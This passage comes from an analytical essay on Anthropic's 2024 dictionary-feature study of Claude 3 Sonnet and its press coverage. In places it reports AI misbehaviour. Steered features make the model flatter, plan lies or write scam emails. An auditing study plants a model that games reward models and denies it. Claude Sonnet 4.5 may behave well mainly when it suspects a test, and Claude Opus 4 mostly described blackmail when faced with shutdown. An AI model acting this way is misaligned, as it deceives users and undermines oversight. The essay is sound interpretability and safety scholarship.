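If each case is weighted by the square of its strength, which is closer to how the training loss measures error, the share is about 94%. This also helps explain why rounding the weak activations to zero has so little effect.

Weighting by strength makes more sense for predicting how the feature affects the model, although the same commenter noted that small activations still matter. Huben's count is more relevant for reading the model, because someone who inferred the bridge just from seeing that its feature was active would be wrong nine times out of ten in this example. Huben describes an alarm that shuts an AI down when its feature for errors in code is active. A low threshold would set the alarm off constantly for other reasons, and a high one would miss some real errors. Anyone who reports an active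 feature should therefore also report how strongly it is active.

Huben also questioned the evidence that features differ from neurons. Few features had a correlation above 0.3 with any neuron, but he got correlations below 0.02 when he simulated unrelated features and neurons, so he considered 0.3 surprisingly high. However, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a feature's activity. The researchers only needed to show that features don't duplicate neurons, and a feature can be related to a neuron far more than chance would predict without duplicating it.

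### When the concept is present and the feature is silent

Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present. Measuring it requires a representative sample of text about the concept, and any method of producing that text could favor some kinds of mention over others. A feature that worked perfectly but stood for something narrower than its label would also fail a test based on that label.

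Anthropic's researchers did make one basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature was the most active feature, on average, in every example. This is impressive for a dictionary trained without any instructions about bridges, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as clear a mention as possible. Huben suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activity each time. This would be easy and would include passing mentions.

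*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports a more systematic test. Researchers generated new text similar to the passages that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on the new text too. Most features usually did. But of 1,347 features with very high explanation scores, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or less of the new text, and 23 responded to a fifth or less. The researchers examined some of these and found that the features did not activate even though the new text resembled the old. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will activate on similar text, although serious failures were uncommon among the best-labelled features.

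A feature can be inactive even when the concept it seems to represent is present, and one cause is the penalty on feature activity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in *A is for Absorption*. In a dictionary of features for the open model Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

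This happens because of the penalty in Anthropic's training loss. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. A dictionary that uses one feature for each incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. But since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can give the "short" feature the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. The penalty is then only about $1.41\lambda$, and the copy is just as accurate. The encoder then learns to switch off "starts with S" for this word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

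The researchers confirmed that the "short" feature had taken over the function of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off removed much of the model's ability to give the first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the part of its direction that represented "starts with S".

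Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other people had released. They also trained ordinary linear probes to recognise first letters, and no dictionary feature did as well. They didn't test Sonnet's dictionaries, but those used the same kind of penalty, and many of Sonnet's concepts form hierarchies like the one between "starts with S" and "short". A feature for deception could be active on most lies but inactive on one particular kind, and someone who looked only at its strongest examples might not notice. An inactive feature is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

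### Golden Gate Claude

A feature could reliably respond to a concept and still have no effect on what the model does. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this when describing their method, so they also used steering. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic put a steered version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, online for 24 hours. It mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its answers. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

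Anthropic pointed out that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it on extra text about bridges, so the demonstration is good evidence that the feature can affect the output. The researchers labeled the feature using only text that activated it, then used the label to predict how the model would behave in conversations where the feature would normally have been inactive. If the label had been badly wrong, the model would probably have talked about something else.

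Like the other experiments with extreme values, the demonstration doesn't show what the feature does at its ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed such large values because they were changing only one feature, while related features are normally active together. If so, the bridge feature may do little by itself in an ordinary sentence. When a feature was set to around 100 times its maximum, the model typically repeated the same token over and over.

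The researchers altered a single feature, so Anthropic's phrase "precise, surgical" is a fair description of where they intervened. The effects were much less precise and spread to questions that had nothing to do with bridges. The demonstration also doesn't support VentureBeat's headline that Anthropic had tricked Claude into "thinking" it was the bridge. The model wrote that it was the bridge while the researchers forced an extremely strong bridge signal into every token, including those of any question about Claude itself, so a mention of the bridge was to be expected.

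The researchers examined the feature for errors in code more thoroughly. They first noticed it on a variable misspelled "rihgt" in Python. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and it was active there too. They also tried "rihgt" in an English sentence, in case the feature responded to any misspelling, but it was not active. It was active when a program divided by zero, an error that involves no misspelling.

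The researchers then steered the feature in both directions. With the feature set to three times its maximum activation, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real error and gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake. With a small change to the prompt, it even rewrote the code correctly, though the researchers say this depended on the prompt's details. These values are still extreme, but suppressing the feature where it is naturally active tells us more about its normal role than adding it where it is normally inactive. The researchers don't claim that the feature covers all errors, and they suspect many other features represent different kinds of error.

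### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

The study came closest to following a line of reasoning when it examined an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To complete it, the model has to get from Bryant to his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. Sonnet answered correctly, and its most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals was Albany.

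The researchers switched off each active feature in turn, which they call ablation, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany. Unlike the bridge experiments, ablation changes a feature from its ordinary value to zero, so it tests what the feature was contributing to this answer. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

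Ablation is slow because the model has to run again for every feature at every position. The researchers therefore also used a quicker estimate, called attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\right)$$

$\mathbf{g}$ measures how much a small increase in each number in the activation would change the gap between the model's scores for Sacramento and Albany. The expression in brackets is the effect of one unit of the feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the number of units present. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 and adds 0.01 to the gap per unit, while another has a strength of 1 and adds 0.5 per unit. The first contributes 0.1 and the second 0.5, even though the first is ten times as active.

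Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most to the answer. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th in activity across the prompt, California 97th, and Los Angeles 162nd. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's strength and the effect of switching it off was 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for attribution.

This qualifies the paper's reply to Huben. For any one feature, strong activations probably do matter more than weak ones. But researchers can learn very little about which features the model is using by comparing how strongly different features activate. Someone who listed Sonnet's most active features as its thoughts would have missed the California feature, which the model needed to answer correctly.

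The team also checked whether these features would appear for any question about Bryant. They asked for his team's biggest rival, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model uses them only when they are relevant.

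In the other prompt, a man called John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete the sentence "John feels". The two features that most favored "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The model had apparently inferred the emotion by the middle layer, before writing the word.

These are the paper's strongest examples of features that show something about how the model reached an answer. But Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer for comparison, the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or places. For some other prompts, it found no intermediate steps between the question and the answer. Even in the Bryant case, the experiment shows that five features contributed to the answer, but not that the model went from Bryant to the Lakers and then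 to California.

### Features about lying, consciousness and Claude itself

An active feature is easiest to overinterpret when its label sounds like a state of mind. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?" They excluded the features that were also active when someone asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

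The researchers concluded that the model's representation of itself draws on common ideas about AI from fiction and is heavily anthropomorphised. They warned that an active feature for dangerous AI doesn't mean the model has malicious goals, and that an active feature for consciousness doesn't mean it is conscious. The model may use features for emotions when it is about to tell someone that it has no emotions. Some of the other features on the list fit this explanation well, including one for words such as "not" and "never" and one for statements that machines lack consciousness.

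The researchers gave a similar warning about lying. A model can know about lies, be able to lie, or actually lie, and a feature for deception is evidence only of the first. Sonnet had learned from many stories about betrayal, so the researchers would have expected it to have such features. They considered it more useful to ask when the features become active.

The paper sometimes gives the same feature two different labels, so the labels also need care. Its main text describes a feature for "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. The passages that activate this feature most strongly include one about a company that fills its website with advertising once it dominates the market, and one about a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The appendix labels the same feature "People exposing their true goals after a triggering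 event", which fits these examples without suggesting anything about AI.

Another feature is labelled "developing biological weapons" in the main text but "discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. If it became active while Sonnet was summarising a newspaper article on arms control, the second label would be accurate, but the first would make it sound as though the model was planning an attack.

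## Had the paper shown that features make AI safer?

Labels such as "unsafe code" and "biological weapons" obviously linked the features to safety, and some reporters claimed more than Anthropic's researchers had. WIRED wrote that suppressing features could make Claude produce safer programs and reduce bias. In TIME, Perrigo reported that Claude wrote harmless code when the researchers suppressed its "unsafe code" neurons. Axios wrote more cautiously that the guardrails of AI models "might also become more reliable".

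Templeton and colleagues write that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They claim only that many features seem plausibly useful, and hope later work will establish whether they are. WIRED and TIME make much stronger claims, because they describe something the researchers had supposedly already done.

### A bug of one byte

In the unsafe-code experiment, Sonnet wrote a short C program that copies the phrase "Hello, World!" to a new place in memory. The phrase has 13 characters and C adds an invisible end marker, so the copy needs 14 bytes. The unmodified model's code reserved 14 bytes and released them at the end. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, the model's code reserved only 13 bytes and never released them, so the copy runs one byte past the reserved space. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of error, called a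 buffer overflow.

Sonnet wrote the harmless code in this experiment when the feature had not been altered. In the paper's text, the researchers don't describe suppressing the feature. To support TIME's claim, they would have needed to find a prompt on which Sonnet normally writes insecure code, then show that suppressing the feature removed the flaw and left a working program.

There is decent evidence that the feature is related to security. The researchers found it by training a simple classifier on a small set of programs to distinguish secure ones from vulnerable ones by their features. It also responds to pictures of people bypassing security measures.

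In most of the paper's other experiments on safety-related features, the researchers also turn a feature up and the model behaves worse.

| Feature | Value, relative to its maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 times | Wrote a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Flattered a user who had made a false claim |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned to lie to the user |
| Gender bias awareness | 5 times | Preferred "she" for a nurse |
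| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write |
| Internal conflict | 2 times | Admitted that it could not forget a word |
| AI assistant | −2 times | Said that it was a person |

In the sycophancy experiment, a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model replied that the phrase goes back to at least the 1800s. With the sycophancy feature turned up, the model called the user "an unmatched genius". This is good evidence that the feature can produce flattery, but the unmodified model was already honest on this prompt, so the experiment couldn't have shown an improvement.

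### Where the suppression claims came from

The paper includes some experiments that suppressed features, but neither of the following results is a gain in safety. Turning down the feature for errors in code made Sonnet ignore a real error. Turning down the assistant feature made it answer "I am a person who is here to help you" when asked who it was, which is less honest than its usual answer.

In its post for general readers, Anthropic mentions "amplifying or suppressing" features but describes only examples of amplification. On safety, it says the techniques "might" help people monitor a model for deception, reduce its bias or remove dangerous subject matter. The policy memo's wording appears to have been similarly tentative.

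The definite claims in WIRED and TIME therefore came from somewhere other than the paper or the post. Perrigo, who had interviewed Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, attributes the harmless-code result to "the researchers." Levy had also talked to the team for WIRED. Since both outlets made much the same claim, they probably had a common source, either the memo or what Anthropic's staff told them. Anthropic may also have run suppression experiments that it left out of the paper. Either way, readers who checked the paper would not have found the evidence for the claim.

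WIRED also reported that Claude offered advice on making weapons when the team activated the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues list more than a dozen features related to weapons, but their text doesn't describe steering any of them. The closest case is a feature for developing methamphetamine, which they say they could steer usefully, but they don't include the model's answer.

Suppressing features for dangerous subjects also might not make a model safer. When someone asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, it began its answer with "I cannot". The researchers estimated that the feature contributing most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harm, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Anthropic similarly presumes in its post that the scam-email feature helps Claude to recognise scams and warn people about them. If the model uses these features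 to recognise harmful requests, turning them off could make it refuse less often, though the paper reports no test of this.

### The word that Sonnet couldn't forget

The experiment that came closest to showing a safety benefit began with a request that Sonnet forget a word. Sonnet claimed that it had, but a language model can't forget a word on request, because the word is still in the text it is processing.

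The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that was active just before this answer. When they set it to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not actually forget information. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

In this case the unmodified model said something false, and steering corrected it at a lower value than in most of the other experiments. But Templeton and colleagues describe it as a case study of "a simple prompt", and a single prompt can't show how often the method would work. They chose the feature after seeing the false answer, and they don't report whether it is also active before true answers. If it is, nobody could use it to detect lies. They also don't report how else the model's behavior changes when the feature is at twice its maximum, and the model would not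 be more honest if it confessed to an inner conflict in every conversation.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

Five months later, Anthropic tested steering more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20. At each setting, they measured the model's bias and general ability, using multiple-choice questions and ten sampled answers per question.

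All 29 features had a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5, where steering only slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Outside the sweet spot, the score fell sharply. If these numbers are on the same scale as those in the original paper, the best-known demonstrations, such as setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10, were well outside that range.

Steering features between −5 and 5 changed the model's bias, but often in ways that readers wouldn't expect from the features' labels. The gender-bias score rose by 10% as the researchers moved the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5, although turning up a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias might be expected to make the model fairer. They suggest that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. The age-bias score rose by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text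 about age.

The political features also had effects that didn't match their labels. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

Turning up features with labels like "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" gave the best results, reducing bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a standard set of questions about social bias. With the "multiple perspectives" feature set to 5, the overall bias score fell by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy. The neutrality feature may have lowered accuracy slightly.

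WIRED's claim about bias was therefore partly right, but Anthropic didn't publish the measurements until October, and the most promising method was to amplify helpful features rather than suppress harmful ones. Anthropic called the results mixed and wrote that steering "may not yet be a reliable way to achieve targeted changes". In a small experiment, the researchers changed the wording of the prompt instead and found this about as effective and precise as steering.

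Anthropic says the surprises arose because the researchers had identified features by the text that activates them, not by what they make the model do. A feature that responds to discussions of discrimination might make the model more biased, less biased or neither. In its account of unsafe code, TIME assumed that a feature works like a switch for the thing it is named after, and these results are a good reason not to assume that.

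Researchers outside Anthropic found a similar trade-off when they tried to make a model refuse harmful requests. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they turned up a feature for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model became harder to jailbreak, but it also refused more harmless requests and did worse on general tests.

### Features against simpler methods

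Even a method that works is of limited use if a simpler one works better. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect with a linear probe instead of a dictionary. They built each probe by taking the difference between the model's average activations on examples of the concept and on counterexamples, using only one or two of each. The probe's direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five, including those for secrecy, sycophancy and errors in code.

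The comparison favored features, but the researchers had chosen cases where features were already known to work and had given the simpler method very few examples. They warned that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested that possibility on a much larger scale, using two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and dictionaries Google had released for them. Each test covered 500 concepts. An AI model wrote training examples for each concept, and the supervised methods could learn from 144 of them, half with the concept and half without.

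In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An AI judge gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2: $c$ for how well it included the concept, $r$ for how well it followed the instruction, and $f$ for fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets zero. This penalises a model that talks fluently about the concept but ignores the question, as Golden Gate Claude often did.

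In the detection test, each method had to pick out passages that contained the concept. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some passages without the concept were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
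| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

On the steering test, prompting, which meant adding written instructions to the request, scored more than five times as high as the dictionary features. The method based on the difference between average activations had failed in five of Anthropic's seven cases, but here it beat the features on both tests. The number of examples probably explains much of this reversal, though the models, dictionaries and measures also differed.

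The last two rows of the table show that bad labels were a large part of the detection problem. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Many dictionaries contained a feature that could detect the concept, but choosing by label had led the researchers to a different one. Choosing features from the examples did not improve steering, which fits Anthropic's finding that the text a feature responds to doesn't reliably predict the feature's effects.

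Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to dictionaries. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the features came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This big improvement suggests that many of the original failures came from choosing the wrong features. But LoRA had scored well below prompting in the original test, and requiring supervision removes part of the dictionary's main advantage, which is finding concepts without examples.

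Dictionaries have also outperformed other methods in some comparisons. Wu and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who wanted to stop a model from writing code that used regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. Dictionary features gave the best available balance between preventing this and preserving the model's other abilities. This is one of the closest published parallels to TIME's claim because the researchers suppressed something unwanted in a program, although regular expressions are not a security flaw.

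### Detecting harmful requests

Anthropic had also suggested using features to monitor a model, which requires only that researchers can read them accurately. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of use in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training classifiers on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. Some classifiers used the model's raw activations and others dictionary features.

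The researchers expected features to help most when the data were poor, so they also tested the classifiers with very few examples, with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, with wrong labels, and on text that differed from the training examples. Classifiers that used features performed best on some datasets. But a researcher who could already choose among several ordinary methods gained no consistent advantage from adding features to them.

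This test is stricter than checking whether features work at all. A classifier based on features can be quite accurate and still add nothing, because the information it uses is also in the raw activations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. Classifiers based on one feature did clearly worse, and those that combined several features did well on familiar kinds of request but less well on new ones.

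The DeepMind team suspected that its dictionaries did worse because they were trained on ordinary text instead of conversations. Training on conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probes. Sonnet's dictionaries were also trained on ordinary text, so better training data might have improved them too, but DeepMind's result suggests that this alone would not have closed the gap.

DeepMind's researchers decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they said they would keep the method as one tool among others. They made the decision partly because their team had limited time, and they thought the field as a whole had probably put too much effort into the method.

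### Looking for a problem nobody has named

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect or change, which is necessary for building a linear probe. Templeton and colleagues had expected features to be most valuable for finding things that researchers "may not have thought to specify in advance".

Anthropic tried this in an auditing exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned from documents about supposed flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit the flaws while denying that it did so.

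Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used dictionary features along with other methods, including searching the training data and trying to get the model to reveal the aim.

The exercise is the best evidence from this period that features can help with a realistic safety task. It doesn't show how much the features contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. The researchers had also planted the problematic aim themselves, and one that arose by accident might leave fewer traces.

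This result can be reconciled with DeepMind's. DeepMind's researchers already knew they were looking for harmful requests, and a probe trained on examples was the better tool. The auditors didn't know what to look for, so they couldn't have trained a probe until they had a suspicion. They could get one from a dictionary, even if its features were too unreliable to confirm it, and then check it by other means.

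Anthropic has since used features in a similar way on models it was about to release. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report from September 2025, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so it might have behaved well only because it recognized the tests. The researchers looked for features that had become more active on test prompts during training, and found some for fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such features, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Suppression here showed that some of the model's good behavior might depend on suspecting a test, whereas WIRED and TIME had described it as a way to make a model safer.

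## How did researchers and commentators judge the claims and the language?

Even people who disliked how Anthropic promoted the study mostly admired the work. Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, linked to the paper on the day it came out and wrote of "big advances" in interpretability. He said Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features", though nobody had checked that millions of them were understandable. His note has no caveats, but it is only a few lines long, and he was recommending the paper, not reviewing it.

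Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long surveys of AI news, reviewed the paper section by section in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) and listed its eight limitations. He covered shrinkage, features spread across layers and the lack of an agreed standard for judging a dictionary, none of which the six news reports mentioned.

Mowshowitz also asked what the researchers had left off their list. He wondered how much of the paper was "kind of a demo" rather than typical results. He looked for an experiment in which the researchers interpreted random live features, but didn't find one. The paper does test 100 random features, but only by comparing them with neurons, so readers still don't know how often a label is right.

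He also worried about what happens when developers act on what they read inside a model. Scott Alexander's *The Story So Far* (2026) explains the problem using a hypothetical model that represents cats by the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose developers penalise the model during training whenever its activity points that way. Training still rewards it for predicting text about cats, so it may store the concept in another direction, where the penalty has no effect. The developers' map, accurate before this training, would then be wrong.

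### The outside expert in the New York Times

Mowshowitz called Kevin Roose's report for the New York Times "reasonably accurate" but worried that it made the study seem a bigger deal than it was. In *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, the version that India's Business Standard printed, Roose (2024) says Anthropic's team is "among the first" to apply these techniques, a more cautious claim than the company's "first ever detailed look". But he overstates the result when he writes that one feature was active "whenever" someone asked Claude to talk about San Francisco. That would mean the feature had perfect sensitivity, and the researchers had trouble measuring sensitivity at all.

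Roose also puts the number of features at roughly 10 million, and GZERO Media probably took its number from him. His figure may be the 12 million live features, rounded, since he quotes Chris Olah and could have gotten it from the team.

Jacob Andreas of MIT, the outside expert in Roose's article, had reviewed a summary of the research. According to Roose, he considered it a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. But reviewing a summary isn't enough to vouch for the quality of the dictionary.

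The Business Standard version does not discuss the study's limitations. The original apparently did, because one of Anthropic's sharpest critics praised its "helpful critical commentary" on them. Business Standard therefore seems to have cut the caveats when it shortened the reporter's article.

### Casper's ten predictions

One critic, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders on 5 May 2024, each with a probability. In *EIS XIII* (2024), which he posted the day the paper came out, he judged that Anthropic had done three of the ten things. He credited it with finding specific features related to safety, for example, but not with showing that features could be used to find and remove a harmful behavior as well as other methods could.

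Casper then scored the paper. An item to which he had given probability $p$ earned $1-p$ points if the researchers had done it and lost $p$ points if they hadn't. If $d$ is 1 for an item they did and 0 for one they didn't, both cases come to $d-p$, and the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(d_i - p_i) = 3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

The probabilities Casper gave the ten items on his own list must therefore have added up to 3.74, which is how many he expected the researchers to complete on average. His statement that the paper "underperformed" rests on a shortfall of less than one item. With one more, the paper would have scored +0.26 and exceeded his expectations. He also reports that the researchers completed every item he had considered more likely than not, and none of the others.

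Casper complained that Anthropic kept presenting "streetlight demos", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The researchers had found features and then shown what those features could do. Casper wanted them to first choose which changes to make in the model's behavior, then try to make them with features and compare the results with other methods. He also pointed out that Anthropic doesn't submit such papers to peer review.

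He accused the company of making "Motte and Bailey" claims, which sound bold but are defended as more modest claims when challenged. One of his examples was the paper's first key result, that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". This is true if it means they produce many such features, but a reader can easily take it to mean that most features are interpretable. Robert Huben, who also praised the study, had a related worry about naming features after their strongest examples.

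Several people defended the paper in the comments under Casper's post. One wrote that it was important to test the method on a much larger model, where it could have worked less well. Another noted that independent researchers could run some of the tests Casper wanted, but not the scaling experiment. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have done the work, but a weaker one for describing it in terms of safety.

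Evidence over the next year mostly supported Casper on whether features were competitive in practice. AxBench came close to the test he had asked for, and features did poorly there, as they did in DeepMind's work on harmful requests. But Casper was slightly unfair when he said that nobody had compared steering by features with a baseline, because the paper's appendix has a small comparison with linear probes.

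### A case against the whole approach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went much further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They argued that researchers had spent more than a decade trying to explain AI systems from their smallest parts upward, with "roughly nonexistent" returns.

Their theoretical argument is that a model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to use. The weights of a current model fill terabytes, while a usable explanation has to be about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Shortening the explanation means leaving out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

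This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model at once, but it is less convincing against explaining one answer at a time. In the Kobe Bryant example, the researchers learned something useful about a single answer from five features, without having to summarise the rest of the model. But the point about rare cases applies directly to the Sonnet study, because the dictionary tended to include common concepts and leave out rare ones.

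Hendrycks and Hiscott also list earlier methods that had looked promising. In one 2021 study, researchers saw a clear pattern in the sentences that strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT, but in a different set of texts the same neuron responded to quite different sentences. Casper had criticised Anthropic for not citing this study. Its result is a good reason to test a feature's label on new kinds of text, as Anthropic did for some features, such as the one for errors in code.

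"Roughly nonexistent" is too strong, because Anthropic's auditing exercise had already given some evidence of a return, although how much the features contributed to that success is unclear. Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a stake in the alternative they recommend, representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. A dictionary feature is also such a pattern, so the two approaches have more in common than the essay suggests.

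### Should anyone say "mind"?

A company can mislead readers without overstating its results if it describes a model as if it were a person, for example by saying that the model thinks. Eryk Salvaggio's *The Black Box Myth* (2025) criticized Axios and other outlets for this kind of language in their coverage of a test of Claude Opus 4, a later Anthropic model. Researchers gave the model emails suggesting that an engineer was about to shut it down and was cheating on his spouse. The prompt left it two options, to blackmail him or accept the shutdown, and 84% of its responses described blackmail.

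Salvaggio argues that the model continued a story in the direction the prompt had set, as it would have if asked for fiction, rather than deciding anything. He thinks "black box" should refer to the difficulty of tracing how training data produced particular connections in the model, but that journalists use it to suggest a hidden moral life. He doesn't discuss the 2024 study, but his objection applies equally to "Mapping the Mind".

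He is less convincing when he writes that "we know how LLMs work" because they associate words in a vast space of numbers. This is true, but too general to show which features Sonnet would use to answer the question about Kobe Bryant. Researchers had to look inside the model to learn that. His objection works well against words such as "decide" and "conscience", but a program can have intermediate steps worth studying even if it doesn't make decisions or have a conscience.

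Fortune (2025) reported that some experts respond to worries about the black box by saying that human minds are often inscrutable too. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, made a similar comparison in Scientific American. Claude had said it solved an equation with a textbook method, which didn't match what went on inside it, and Lindsey said that people may not know how they do arithmetic in their heads either. But he guessed that when Claude describes its conscious experience, it is "more likely than not" making things up. The comparison with people therefore doesn't justify taking Claude's account of itself at face value.

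Many writers used quotation marks to show that a word shouldn't be taken literally. Fast Company's *Anthropic takes a look into the 'black box' of AI models*, a newsletter about the 2024 result, put them around "think" and "black box", but quotation marks alone don't explain what a word stands for. Alexander also puts "reading an AI's mind" in quotation marks, but he does better by explaining one of his terms. When he writes that a model "tries" to evade a penalty, he explains that the process is more like connections rearranging themselves.

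### Whom did the publicity serve?

In his harshest criticism, Casper wondered whether Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing", meaning the use of safety research to win favor on social media, in the news and with governments. He cited the many posts the company and its employees publish with every paper, and said Anthropic seemed to have "orchestrated" the New York Times article.

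The article's timing is weak evidence for that charge, because research organisations routinely brief reporters before a paper comes out, and the reporter still decides what to write. Casper himself says the article includes useful criticism.

Casper's more serious example was a policy memo from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had dismissed worries about black boxes by claiming that recent advances "have resolved this issue". He thought that the way Anthropic presented its work had contributed to this claim. He was writing on the day the Sonnet paper came out, so the memo must have drawn on earlier research.

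One commenter replied that Anthropic had never made such a claim, and quoted Olah's remark to the New York Times that "lots of other challenges" remained. Another accused the firm of lying to governments. Casper agreed that Anthropic's team was good at listing what remained to be done, but he thought researchers should write defensively because people with a vested interest will misuse their words. The firm was responsible for its false statement, but Casper's advice is still sensible, especially for titles and summaries, which people quote without the limitations.

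Salvaggio sees a commercial motive in describing AI systems as mysterious black boxes, which he says helps the industry sell them. If a company can't control its product, customers may conclude that it is badly made, unless the lack of control inspires awe. On Casper's account, by contrast, Anthropic gains when people believe that it is opening the black box. Both may be right, but if almost any story about AI can benefit the company that tells it, the benefit is not evidence that the story is false.

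Salvaggio also distinguishes interpretability from transparency, by which he means publishing the training data, the standards for choosing it, and the hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. Companies could disclose these without any new science. The distinction fits the Sonnet study, in which Anthropic described the inside of its model in unusual detail but did not disclose the model's size.

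### Amodei's case for attention

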